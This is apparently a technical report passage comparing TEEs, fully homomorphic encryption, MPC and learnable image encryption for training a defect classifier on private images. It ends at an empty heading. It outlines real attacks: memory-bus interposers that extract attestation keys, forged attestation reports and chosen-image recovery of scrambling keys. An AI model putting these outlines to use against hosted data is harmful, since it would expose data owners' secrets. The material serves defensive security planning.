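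The consultant has to divide the training code into two parts. The data-handling code runs in a separate TEE for each dataset owner, where it reads the images and computes gradients. The model-updating code runs in another TEE and uses the combined gradients to change the weights, without ever receiving the images.

The gradients could still reveal something about the training data, so a coordinating component in another TEE gives each data-handling component a mask. This is a set of large random numbers that the component adds to its gradients. Suppose the two owners' gradients for one weight are 0.40 and 0.10, and the masks are 7.31 and −7.29. The model-updating code receives 7.71 and −7.19, which are meaningless separately but add up to 0.52, close to the true total of 0.50. The extra 0.02 is deliberate noise that provides differential privacy (DP), a limit on how much any single record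 can affect the model.

These protections would be useless if the consultant's code could send images out by another route. Citadel++ therefore runs the data-handling code in a sandbox, a restricted process with no network connection except to the Citadel++ software that started it. Each training step gets a new process with a clean file system and only the images for that step, so the code cannot collect images in a hidden file and release them later. To save time, Citadel++ keeps a pool of these processes ready.

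The sandbox slowed the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer for text, by 3.6% with batches of 64 examples. Smaller models slowed more, because they spend less time computing for each transfer in and out of the sandbox. With the same batch size, the slowdown was 8.8% for a six-layer image network and 44.3% for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Across all the tests, the slowdown ranged from 1.9% to 56.2%.

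Chen and colleagues also report speedups of up to 543 times on CPUs and 113 times on GPUs over earlier privacy-preserving systems. Both figures come from comparisons with Pencil, which protects the data with cryptography and needs no TEE. Pencil could not train the transformer, so both speedups were measured on the two small networks. With the smallest network and batches of 64, Citadel++ was slightly slower than Pencil on a GPU.

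Citadel++ ran at about the same speed as two other baselines. One was the original Citadel, which also uses TEEs but requires the dataset owners to inspect the data-handling code. The other was federated learning with DP, in which the owners train on their own machines and share only model updates. So Citadel++ adds protection with little loss of speed compared with those methods, and the factor of 543 mostly reflects the difference between computing on readable numbers inside a TEE and computing with cryptography. Citadel++'s protection depends on the TEE working as its maker promises, which Chen and colleagues assume.

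### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break this assumption. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and the server's board. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000, whereas experts had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. WireTap monitored the memory traffic of Intel's SGX. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses while the server was running, which let the attackers corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

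The third attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory and also breaks Intel's TDX. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer that hobbyists could build for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to steer the secret data to the memory module under observation.

TEE.fail exploits a weakness much like reusing a nonce in file encryption. Server TEEs encrypt memory without a fresh number for each write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data has repeated, and can gradually work out a secret key. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers avoided this, but they supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with up to 1 TB on servers.

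The researchers used this method to extract a key that attestation depends on from an Intel server whose official status was up to date. With it they could sign reports for machines that had no TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. On an AMD system, they recovered a signing key from inside a confidential VM.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reported that Intel does not plan one either. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Both companies had already excluded physical attacks in earlier documents, but this exclusion fits awkwardly with the usual reason for renting a TEE,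 which is to keep data from the company that owns the server.

If the cloud company itself wanted the manufacturer's images, it would have the server, the operating system and as much time as it needed. It could extract an attestation key from one Intel machine, start an unprotected virtual machine, and use the key to sign a report containing the exact measurement that the manufacturer expects. The key service would accept the report and release all 100 data keys, and its log would look the same as after a normal run.

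*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a stranger could hardly do this in a large company's data centre, which has armed guards and biometric locks. According to the post, the attack takes 15 minutes. The guards work for the operator, though, so they protect the manufacturer from outsiders and perhaps from a single dishonest technician, but not from the operator's management. A small firm that rents out GPUs in someone else's building has less reputation to lose than a large cloud company, and the manufacturer may not know who can open the racks.

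The attacks have continued in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a hardware attack that silently drops writes to memory, so that the old contents remain. Other attacks need no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misdirected traffic between parts of an AMD processor while the server was starting. They could then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time and required no code inside the victim's VM. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found a related way for a malicious hypervisor to trick AMD's security processor.

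Intel's TDX has software weaknesses too. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) attacked it through a side channel, inferring information from traces the VM's activity left on hardware it shares with the host.

These software attacks worry the manufacturer more than the interposers do, because an intruder with an administrator's password could carry them out remotely. Chip makers do treat them as flaws to fix, but the fixes take time. The Hacker News reported that AMD listed its first updates for two SEV-SNP flaws, called Mior and Skyfall, on 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December.

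### SENTRA: splitting the data as well

*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) combines TEEs with multi-party computation (MPC) so that a single broken TEE reveals nothing useful. In MPC, several servers compute jointly on random-looking shares of the data. An attacker who breaks into one TEE finds only its shares, and needs a certain number of shares to recover an image.

Before any machine may store or process shares, SENTRA attests all the participating TEEs together and enforces "hardware exclusivity", which presumably prevents two of them from running on the same hardware. It stores the shares with version numbers so that an attacker cannot restore an old state without being noticed, and it can redistribute them when a machine fails or leaves. The prototype recovered from a failure in about eight seconds.

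Running SENTRA inside TEEs reduced its speed by 8.3%. The software-only version trained 1.29 times as fast as CrypTen, an existing MPC library. Peak throughput was 8.89 training examples per second. If the manufacturer's images trained at that rate, one pass would take a little over three hours and thirty passes almost four days. MPC, rather than the TEE, accounts for most of that time.

SENTRA's protection against a dishonest operator depends on who owns the machines. If one cloud company hosts all of them, it can attack several TEEs, or use one stolen key to forge reports for machines without a working TEE. The design makes more sense with machines from several companies that are unlikely to conspire, although sending shares between them would probably slow training further.

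### What to check in an attestation report

In practice, most owners must decide whether the attestation report justifies releasing the data keys. The manufacturer's key service can check the following automatically, either itself or through attested software in the VM.

| Part of the report | What the owner should require | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Certificates that lead to a root certificate the owner already holds, none of them revoked | The cloud company invents a report |
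| Random number and public key | The number just sent, and the key that will receive the data keys | The cloud company replays or relays someone else's report |
| Versions | Firmware and microcode that include the latest security fixes | An intruder uses a published flaw |
| Processor settings | Debugging off; on AMD, simultaneous multithreading off | The host can look inside or interfere |
| GPU | Confidential mode on, firmware that matches NVIDIA's references, NVLink encryption on if there are several GPUs | Images or gradients travel unencrypted |
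| Software measurement | Exactly the value that the owner calculated | Altered software receives the data keys |
| Processor identity | A processor on a list agreed with the cloud company | Someone uses a key stolen from another machine |

The multithreading setting, which lets two programs share a processor core, is on the list because *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that leaving it on undermines the integrity of SEV-SNP. The list of processors follows a suggestion by Chuang and colleagues, who also mention checking that a machine is in a secure data centre. Either measure defeats an outsider with a stolen key, but neither helps if the suspect is the company that runs the data centre, because the forged report can then come from a listed processor in the secure data centre.

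A matching measurement can also leave much of the machine's software unchecked. Chen and colleagues warn that the standard report for a confidential VM covers only the initial contents of its memory, typically the virtual firmware that starts everything else. It leaves out the kernel (the core of the operating system), the files the kernel needs to start, and the main file system, which usually holds the training software. The cloud company could replace any of these without changing the measurement.

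Citadel++ closes this gap by placing the hashes of the kernel, its startup files and its startup settings inside the firmware. The measurement then covers them, and the firmware loads nothing else. The report also includes the hash of a policy that lists the permitted software packages with their hashes and disables remote logins. If remote logins were allowed, an administrator could log in after the attestation and install a program that copies the images. An owner who rents a ready-made confidential VM should ask the provider which of these parts the measurement covers and whether the owner can reproduce the measurement.

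Files that the job loads after the measurement need their own protection. If an unmeasured settings file sets the number of training passes, someone could change the number from thirty to fifteen without affecting the attestation report. The images are also unmeasured, so the training software has to check their authentication tags and the manufacturer's signed list of hashes. Attestation doesn't detect mistakes in the approved software, such as a debugging option that saves sample images to an unencrypted disk. It doesn't detect false labels from a bribed labeller either, so the owner has to screen for those separately.

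## Training on encrypted or secret-shared data

Attacks such as TEE.fail show that a dataset owner who relies on a TEE must also trust the chip maker and anyone who can open the server. Two cryptographic methods avoid this reliance. The first, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them and return an encrypted model that only the key's owner can decrypt. The second is MPC, which SENTRA runs inside TEEs. Both methods work on ordinary machines, but they are so much slower than a TEE that they limit what the manufacturer could train.

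### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Most FHE schemes hide a number behind a mask that only the key holder can remove, and add a little random error, called noise. In a simplified form, the encryption of a number *m* is a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is random and

*b* = *a* × *s* + *e* + Δ × *m*

Here *s* is the secret key, *e* is the noise, and Δ is a fixed scaling factor that keeps the message well above the noise. The key holder computes *b* − *a* × *s*, which leaves Δ × *m* + *e*, and divides by Δ.

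Suppose the key *s* is 123 and Δ is 1,000. Encrypting 3 with *a* = 457 and *e* = 2 gives the pair (457, 59,213). Encrypting 4 with *a* = 210 and *e* = −1 gives (210, 29,829). A server that knows neither number can add the pairs to get (667, 89,042). The key holder then computes 89,042 − 667 × 123 = 7,001 and divides by 1,000 to get 7.001, which rounds to 7. Real schemes use thousands of secret numbers instead of one. Without the noise *e*, an attacker with enough ciphertexts of known numbers could still find the key by solving simultaneous linear equations.

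Multiplication is harder. The two ciphertexts contain 3,002 and 3,999 under their masks. The server can combine them into a ciphertext that contains the product, 12,004,998. The scale is now Δ², or a million, and dividing by it gives about 12.005. The new mask depends on *s*² as well as *s*, so the server uses a public helper key to return the ciphertext to its usual form.

The product is also much larger than the original values. FHE schemes calculate with remainders after division by a large number called the modulus, and the hidden value has to stay below it. A modulus of 100,000 is big enough for 7,001 but not for 12,004,998. The owner therefore starts with a very large modulus. After each multiplication, the server divides everything by Δ, which restores the scale but shrinks the modulus by the same factor.

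Once the modulus is nearly used up, the server cannot multiply any more. How much of it a computation uses depends on its multiplicative depth, the length of the longest chain of multiplications that each need the previous result. Computing (*a* × *b*) × (*c* × *d*) takes three multiplications but has a depth of two, because neither of the first two needs the other's result. Additions use almost none of the modulus.

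Bootstrapping removes the limit. The server runs a version of the decryption procedure on the ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same number, whose modulus is large again. Craig Gentry introduced the idea in 2009, and it still takes more computation than any other operation in FHE. In *ReBoot*, Pirillo and Colombo (2025) trained small neural networks with CKKS, the FHE scheme that most machine-learning work uses because it handles fractions. One training step of their smallest network needs a depth of 8, and bootstrapping needs another 16. Bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time for a step. In CKKS, it also leaves the accumulated noise in place, so training has to tolerate the noise as it would a rounding error.

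Faster bootstrapping is possible at lower precision. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) reports refreshing 32,768 numbers in 473 milliseconds on a gaming GPU, with about 17.5 bits of precision, or one part in 180,000. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports 6.1 milliseconds for the same number of values on a newer GPU, but with 7.4 bits, or one part in 170. That is probably too coarse for the weights of a model in training, because a single step often changes a weight by less than that and the change would be lost to rounding. The method may suit other parts of the calculation, since it can apply a function such as the sigmoid during the refresh.

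### One step of logistic regression

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that can sort cracks from scratches. It has one weight for each input number. The model multiplies each input *x* by its weight *w*, adds the results to get a score *z*, and turns the score into a probability of "crack" with the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). If the label *y* is 1 for a crack and 0 for a scratch, one training step on one image changes each weight as follows:

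new *w* = old *w* − step size × (σ(*z*) − *y*) × *x*

A server that can only add and multiply cannot compute the sigmoid, which needs an exponential and a division. It uses a polynomial instead, for example

*p*(*z*) = 0.5 + 0.197*z* − 0.004*z*³

which stays within about 0.05 of the sigmoid for scores between −5 and 5. Suppose the manufacturer describes a mark on a casting by its length, 0.8, and its darkness, 0.5. The weights are 1.0 and −0.4, the step size is 0.1, and the mark is a crack.

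1. The score is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.
2. The polynomial gives a probability of 0.617. The true sigmoid would give 0.646.
3. The error is 0.617 − 1 = −0.383.
4. Multiplying the error by the two inputs gives the gradients, −0.306 and −0.191.
5. The new weights are 1.031 and −0.381. With the true sigmoid they would be 1.028 and −0.382.

An FHE server does the same arithmetic on ciphertexts, so its operator can't see the inputs, the label or the weights, or tell whether the model is improving. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the step size and the number of steps have to be fixed before training starts, since nobody at the server can watch the loss and adjust them.

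### How large the ciphertexts are

CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext, so that one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. The ciphertext consists of two long lists of coefficients. The length of each list is the ring dimension, and the ciphertext holds half that many numbers. With a ring dimension of 65,536 and a 1,500-bit modulus, its size is

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 bits ≈ 24.6 MB

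It holds 32,768 numbers, which would take 262 KB as ordinary 8-byte values, so encryption makes them about 94 times larger. A smaller ring would not be safe with such a large modulus. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) gives a modulus limit of about 438 bits for a ring dimension of 16,384 at the usual 128-bit security level, where the best known attacks need around 2¹²⁸ operations.

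If the manufacturer shrinks its images to 128 by 128 grey pixels, each ciphertext holds two images. The 100,000 images then need 50,000 ciphertexts, or 1.2 TB, compared with 1.6 GB for the same pixels unencrypted at one byte each. The manufacturer can roughly halve the upload by sending a short seed from which the server regenerates the random half of each ciphertext. It can reduce the upload further by encrypting the images with a smaller modulus, if the calculation allows it.

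Packing makes it slower to add up the numbers inside a ciphertext, because the server has to shift them along and add the shifted copy to the original. Summing all 32,768 numbers takes 15 rounds of this, and each shift takes about as much computation as a multiplication. The helper keys and intermediate results also take up a lot of the server's memory. Pirillo and Colombo needed 76 GB at peak to train a network that took up 52 MB in its finished encrypted form.

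### When a score leaves the polynomial's interval

The polynomial in the example approximates the sigmoid well only while scores stay between −5 and 5. At a score of 10, the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, but the polynomial gives −1.53. If the model correctly gives a crack a score of 10, the error should be about zero, but the server computes −1.53 − 1 = −2.53 and changes the weights to push the score even higher. At a score of 20, the error is −28.6, and the next push is eleven times as strong.

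Zhou and colleagues observed this on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, with a polynomial meant for scores between −7 and 7. By step 1,080 the scores ranged from −15 to 10. Six steps later one had reached nearly −4,000, and soon afterwards the numbers overflowed. They ran this test without encryption so they could watch the scores. An FHE server would have kept training, and the owner would have decrypted a useless model. A wider interval helps only up to a point, because the same kind of polynomial then fits less closely. For one polynomial of degree 7, the error was about 0.02 between −7 and 7 but 0.19 when the interval was widened to between −20 and 20.

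Earlier work chose the interval by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues instead limit the weights, which also limits the scores. They add a barrier term to the loss:

−λ × ln(Θ − ‖*w*‖²)

‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, Θ is its upper limit, and λ sets the strength of the barrier. As ‖*w*‖² approaches Θ, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and the loss rises sharply. The barrier adds 2λ*w* / (Θ − ‖*w*‖²) to each weight's gradient. With Θ = 10 and λ = 0.001, this is a negligible 0.0004 × *w* when ‖*w*‖² is 5, but 0.2 × *w* when ‖*w*‖² is 9.99. The server cannot divide, so it needs a second polynomial to approximate this fraction.

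If every input lies between −1 and 1 and there are *m* inputs, no score can exceed √*m* × ‖*w*‖. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the weights at every step, taking into account the errors of both polynomials. The owner can therefore choose a safe interval before seeing any results. With the same polynomial and the barrier added, scores on Adult stayed between −7 and 7 and training converged.

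Limiting the weights also saves time. Zhou and colleagues wanted the finished model to have differential privacy, so they had to limit each record's influence. The usual method is gradient clipping, in which the server shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length. Under FHE, this takes a comparison, a square root and a division for every example, each computed with a polynomial. Limiting the weights also limits the gradients, so clipping becomes unnecessary. The depth per step falls from 24 to 9, with 8 for the gradient and 1 for the weight update. The barrier has a depth of 6, but the server computes it alongside the gradient, so it doesn't add to the total.

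The encrypted training experiments used logistic regression on two datasets. One was a compressed version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with only the digits 3 and 8. The other was Credit, which is about customers who default on credit card payments. Each training step used about 100 examples and 50 processor threads.

| Dataset and ring dimension | Seconds per step, with clipping | Seconds per step, without clipping | Accuracy, with and without clipping |
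|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32,768 | 187 | 58 | 93.62%, 93.99% |
| Credit, 32,768 | 164 | 54 | 78.00%, 77.99% |
| MNIST, 131,072 | 1,814 | 351 | 93.77%, 93.97% |
| Credit, 131,072 | 1,843 | 343 | 77.96%, 77.99% |

Only the runs with the larger ring are labelled as having 128-bit security, so their slower times are the better basis for planning. Accuracy was at most 1.82 percentage points lower than with private training on unencrypted data, with the largest loss on MNIST. Encrypted training with clipping lost about as much, which suggests that the small batches caused more of the loss than the barrier did.

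At 351 seconds per step, the manufacturer's 30,000 steps would take about four months. The result would be a single-layer model, which is unlikely to classify faults well from raw pixels. The proof covers only smooth, convex losses, which have a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks don't have such losses, so the proof does not yet apply to larger models.

### The largest networks trained under FHE

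People have trained neural networks under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and the largest published examples vary widely in how much of the work the server does on encrypted data.

| Source | Network | What the training changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihara | One hidden layer, 6,784 weights | All weights, from scratch | 49 minutes for ten passes over 4,800 images |
| Pirillo and Colombo | Up to three hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 32 units | All weights, from scratch | 190 seconds per step with one hidden layer, 630 with two |
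| Rho and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Small added matrices | 7 to 202 hours per pass |
| Frery and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion weights | Small added matrices, which the owner keeps | 58 minutes for one step on 16 tokens |

Mihara's run is the clearest case of complete training. The server received encrypted MNIST images of 14 by 14 pixels and trained the network without further contact with the data owner. The finished model classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. This was a single run from one set of starting weights. Most of the speed came from keeping the whole calculation, including bootstrapping, on the GPU. A hundred steps took just under five minutes on the GPU and almost four hours on a CPU.

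Without encryption, the entire run needs roughly two billion additions and multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Encryption therefore makes training thousands of times slower, even with the best code of November 2026. At Mihara's rate, the manufacturer's thirty passes would take just over two days, but only if the images were 14 by 14 pixels. A hairline crack would be invisible at that size. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, nearly 4,000 times as many as this network.

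Deeper networks are harder to train on encrypted data because normal training passes the error back through every layer, and each layer adds to the multiplicative depth. Pirillo and Colombo avoid this by attaching a small classifier to each hidden layer and training the layer on that classifier's error alone. By their formula, this saves 3 levels of depth with three hidden layers and 22 with ten. They report 96.77% accuracy on MNIST for three hidden layers, but from unencrypted runs of the same algorithm. They checked that encrypted and unencrypted training agreed, but only on the smallest network. Mihara estimates that the settings in their released code provide about 121 bits of security, short of the 128 they aimed for.

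Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, is easier than training from scratch because most of the weights can stay fixed and unencrypted. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small text model in the style of BERT, an early transformer. They used LoRA, a common technique that leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a small correction *AB*. In their model, *W* has 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, while *A* and *B* together have 3,072. The server holds *W* unencrypted, and multiplying the encrypted text by an unencrypted matrix was 4.6 times as fast as multiplying it by an encrypted one.

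They also replaced softmax, the function that determines how much each word in a transformer's input influences the processing of the others. Softmax requires division and finding the largest number in a list, both of which are hard to do with polynomials. Their substitute needs only an exponential of negative numbers and took 1.4 seconds instead of 9. Together the two changes made fine-tuning almost seven times as fast. Even so, one pass over QNLI, a set of about 105,000 pairs of questions and sentences, would take more than eight days on the team's eight GPUs. The manufacturer's dataset is about the same size.

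The average score over six language tasks fell from 0.707 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.662 with Rho and colleagues' encrypted method. They call the loss of accuracy minimal, but on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy dropped from 90% to 82%. About two-thirds of the average loss also appeared when they ran their modified model without encryption, so most of it comes from adapting the model to FHE.

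The billion-weight model in the table comes from *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work differently between the server and the data owner. The server only multiplies encrypted data by the public weights of Llama. After each multiplication, the owner decrypts the result, adds its own secret LoRA correction, applies the functions that FHE cannot handle, encrypts the result again and sends it back. This needs no bootstrapping, and the owner does only a tiny share of the arithmetic, but the owner has to stay online throughout. One step took 58 minutes on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a million tokens would take almost seven years, though more servers could shorten this by processing tokens in parallel. Frery and colleagues consider fully encrypted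 training too computationally demanding for large language models at present.

Work on encrypted inference uses much larger networks, and its results can be mistaken for training results. Despite its title, *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports only inference. Its ResNet-20 classified small encrypted colour photographs in 8.86 seconds each, and its ResNet-34 took 28.14 seconds. Training has to run the same forward pass, then compute gradients and update weights that are also encrypted. At the ResNet-20 speed, thirty passes over the manufacturer's images would take ten months for the forward computation alone.

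Any model that FHE can train today is small enough for the manufacturer to train on its own office computer, in less time than it would take to encrypt and upload the data. FHE training makes more sense when the obstacle isn't computing power. For instance, the manufacturer's partner company might be unwilling to show its images to anyone, and Zhou and colleagues note that their method extends to several owners who each encrypt their own data and then decrypt the model together. A company that offers fine-tuning might also want to keep its base model to itself, as in Rho and colleagues' design.

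Encryption does not stop a malicious server from changing the data, either. A server that can compute on encrypted labels can replace each label *y* with 1 − *y*, which swaps the "crack" and "scratch" labels without decrypting them. The FHE systems described here assume an honest-but-curious server.

### Splitting numbers between two servers

MPC avoids very large ciphertexts by giving each server only part of the information. To split a secret number between two servers, the owner picks a random number as the first share and chooses the second so that the two add up to the secret. For example, if arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, the owner could split 12 into 67 and 45, because they add up to 112, whose last two digits are 12. Either share alone could come from any secret number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

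The servers can add two secrets without communicating. Suppose they also hold shares of 7, namely 31 and 76. Server A adds its two shares to get 98, and server B adds its two to get 121, which is 21 modulo 100. Together these make 119, which is 19 modulo 100, the sum of 12 and 7.

To multiply, the servers need a triple prepared in advance, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers hold shares of all three numbers without knowing any of them. In this example, *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 15.

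| | Server A | Server B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret *x* | 67 | 45 | 12 |
| Secret *y* | 31 | 76 | 7 |
| Random *a* | 80 | 25 | 5 |
| Random *b* | 14 | 89 | 3 |
| Product *c* | 60 | 55 | 15 |
| *d* = *x* − *a*, which both servers reveal | 87 | 20 | 7 |
| *f* = *y* − *b*, which both servers reveal | 17 | 87 | 4 |

Both servers now know that *d* is 7 and *f* is 4, which tells them nothing about *x* and *y* because *a* and *b* are random. Since *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *f*,

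*x* × *y* = *c* + *d* × *b* + *f* × *a* + *d* × *f*

Each server can work out its share of the first three terms alone, and server A also adds *d* × *f*. Server A gets 60 + 7 × 14 + 4 × 80 + 28 = 506, which is 6 modulo 100. Server B gets 55 + 7 × 89 + 4 × 25 = 778, which is 78. The two shares add up to 84, which is 12 × 7. The servers must then throw the triple away. If they used the same *a* to hide two different secrets, the difference between the revealed values would be the difference between the secrets, much as with a reused nonce.

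Real systems use 64-bit numbers rather than two digits, so each pixel becomes an 8-byte share on each server. The manufacturer's shrunken images would take 13 GB per server, about a hundredth of their size under FHE. MPC also doesn't limit the depth of a computation or require bootstrapping.

Most later work on training neural networks this way stems from Mohassel and Zhang's *SecureML* (2017). Data owners secret-share their data between two servers, which train a linear regression, logistic regression or neural network model and end up with shares of it. Unlike an FHE server limited to polynomials, MPC servers can also compare two shared numbers, though comparisons take extra time. SecureML could therefore replace the sigmoid with a function that is 0 below −0.5, 1 above 0.5 and a straight line in between. This function stays between 0 and 1 however large the score becomes, while a polynomial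 would grow without limit.

### Collusion and communication

If the two servers pool their shares, they can recover the entire dataset with one addition per number, leaving no trace that the owner could find. The protection therefore depends on choosing operators who will not collude against the owner and will not both be breached by the same intruder. The manufacturer could solve this by running one server itself, but that server does about as much work as the other, so a manufacturer with such a machine might not need the cloud. Some protocols use three servers and stay secure as long as no two collude. These protocols are faster but require another independent company.

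The other difficulty is communication, because each multiplication requires the servers to exchange the hidden values *d* and *f*. SecureML reduced the volume by using a triple of matrices instead of single numbers. For example, a layer that multiplies 100 images of 1,000 numbers each by a 1,000 × 500 matrix of weights performs 50 million multiplications. Each server would have to send 800 MB if it treated them one by one. With a matrix triple, each server sends only the masked images and the masked weights, which total 4.8 MB.

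The servers also have to wait for each other. If a training step takes 200 exchanges in sequence and the servers are in cities 50 milliseconds apart, each step involves 10 seconds of waiting. Over the manufacturer's 30,000 steps, that is three and a half days of waiting, in addition to the computing time. Within one data centre, at 0.2 milliseconds per exchange, the wait would be 20 minutes. MPC is therefore fastest when the servers are close together, but that is also where a single operator or intruder is most likely to gain access to both.

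GPUs have made the calculation itself much faster. Watson, Wagh and Popa's *Piranha* (2022) moved three MPC protocols to GPUs, including the one from SecureML, and trained a version of VGG, a well-known image classifier, in a little over a day. This network has roughly 15 million weights, about 2,000 times as many as Mihara's. Training it on a GPU without protection takes minutes, so Piranha was probably hundreds of times slower. *Orca* (2024), by Jawalkar and colleagues, was 26 times as fast as Piranha on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and sent 98 times less data. It also fixed a rounding step that was insecure in earlier systems. Part of Orca's advantage comes from preparing large amounts of random material in advance, so a fair comparison has to include the time and storage this requires.

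Even at its peak speed, SENTRA would take almost four days to complete the manufacturer's thirty passes. That would be acceptable for a model that the manufacturer retrains once a year, but a serious delay for an engineer who wants to try twenty settings first.

### Choosing between FHE, MPC and TEEs

Of the three methods, only a TEE adds little overhead to training a classifier on 100,000 photographs. MPC is a realistic alternative for a manufacturer that distrusts chip makers, can find two independent operators and can wait a few days. FHE requires the least trust, but no published work comes close to training a useful image classifier with it. All three make false labels harder to find, because nobody at the server can see the data.

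| | FHE | MPC | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner must trust to keep the data secret | Nobody, as long as the owner guards the key | The server operators, not to combine their shares | The chip maker, and everyone who can open the server |
| Slowdown | Thousands of times | Very roughly tens to hundreds of times with GPUs on a fast network | 1.1 to 1.25 times on one recent GPU server |
| Feasible model size | Thousands of weights from scratch, or small corrections to a two-layer transformer | Image classifiers with roughly 15 million weights | Language models with at least 40 billion weights |
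| Who receives the model | Only the key holder can decrypt it; the server may also keep the encrypted model and return encrypted predictions | Whoever receives the shares from all the servers | Whoever the attested software sends it to, normally the owner |

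## Scrambling data so that ordinary training software can still use it

Learnable encryption hides less about the data than FHE and MPC, which are slow because they hide everything from the servers. The dataset owner applies a secret transformation to every image, and the cloud company trains on the results with ordinary software at close to normal speed. Because the model is trained on transformed images, the owner also has to transform each new photograph before the model classifies it, using the same key in most schemes. The transformation is meant to make the images unintelligible to people while keeping enough structure for a neural network to learn from.

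### Scrambling a 4 by 4 image

*Learnable Image Encryption* (Tanaka, 2018) introduced the idea with a simple method. It divides the image into small square blocks. In every block, it reverses the brightness at the same positions (a value *x* becomes 255 − *x*) and shuffles the positions in the same way.

Suppose a 4 by 4 grey image shows a dark crack running diagonally across light metal and is divided into 2 by 2 blocks. In each block, the secret key inverts the brightness of the top-right pixel, then moves the top-left pixel to the top right, the top-right to the bottom left, the bottom-left to the bottom right and the bottom-right to the top left.

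```
Original              Scrambled
210 205 | 200  60     202 210 | 198 200
208 202 |  55 198      50 208 | 195  55
--------+--------     --------+--------
204  58 | 203 207     199 204 | 201 203
 52 199 | 206 201     197  52 |  48 206
```

The diagonal is gone, but both blocks that contained the crack now have their dark pixel at the bottom right, while both blocks of plain metal have it at the bottom left. A network can learn that difference as easily as the original one.

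The first layer of an image network computes weighted sums of nearby pixels. If that layer looks at exactly one block at a time, shuffling the pixels only means that it has to learn the same weights in a different order. Reversed pixels are no obstacle either, because

*w* × *x* = 255*w* − *w* × (255 − *x*)

so a negative weight and a constant give the same result. Tanaka added a first layer of this kind and tested 4 by 4 colour blocks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 88.4% for unscrambled images. With an older image cipher that was not designed for learning, it was 46.8%. Tanaka did not test any attacks.

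Vision transformers suit this method well because they cut an image into square patches and begin with a weighted sum over each patch. But *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) reports that a transformer already trained on normal images becomes significantly less accurate unless the owner also encrypts the model's first layer. If the owner starts from a public model and only reorders that layer's weights to match the scrambled pixels, the cloud company could work out the key by comparing the reordered weights with the published ones.

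### Reading the key from one image

Tanaka's method has too many possible keys to try them all, since the 48 values in a 4 by 4 colour block can go in about 10⁶¹ different orders. But Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, found the key without searching for it. Their attacker gets the owner's software to scramble an image the attacker has chosen. In the example above, a block containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 would come out as 4, 1, 253 and 3, which reveals every move and the one reversal. By their formula, a single block with 48 suitably chosen values is enough to find the key for Tanaka's version.

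The manufacturer's labelling contractor could slip such a test image into the files it returns, and anyone who then obtained the scrambled dataset could unscramble all of it. A photograph the manufacturer has already published might also work, if the attacker can work out which scrambled image was made from it.

Changing the key for every image prevents this attack, but it may not be enough. Sirichotedumrong, Kinoshita and Kiya proposed a scheme that allows this. It leaves each pixel in place, reverses some of its colour values and shuffles its red, green and blue. With 6 possible colour orders and 8 combinations of reversals, each pixel has only 48 possible originals. Chang and Case chose the one closest in colour to a neighbouring pixel they had already decoded, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. This made the objects recognisable without any key.

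### Later schemes and what they leak

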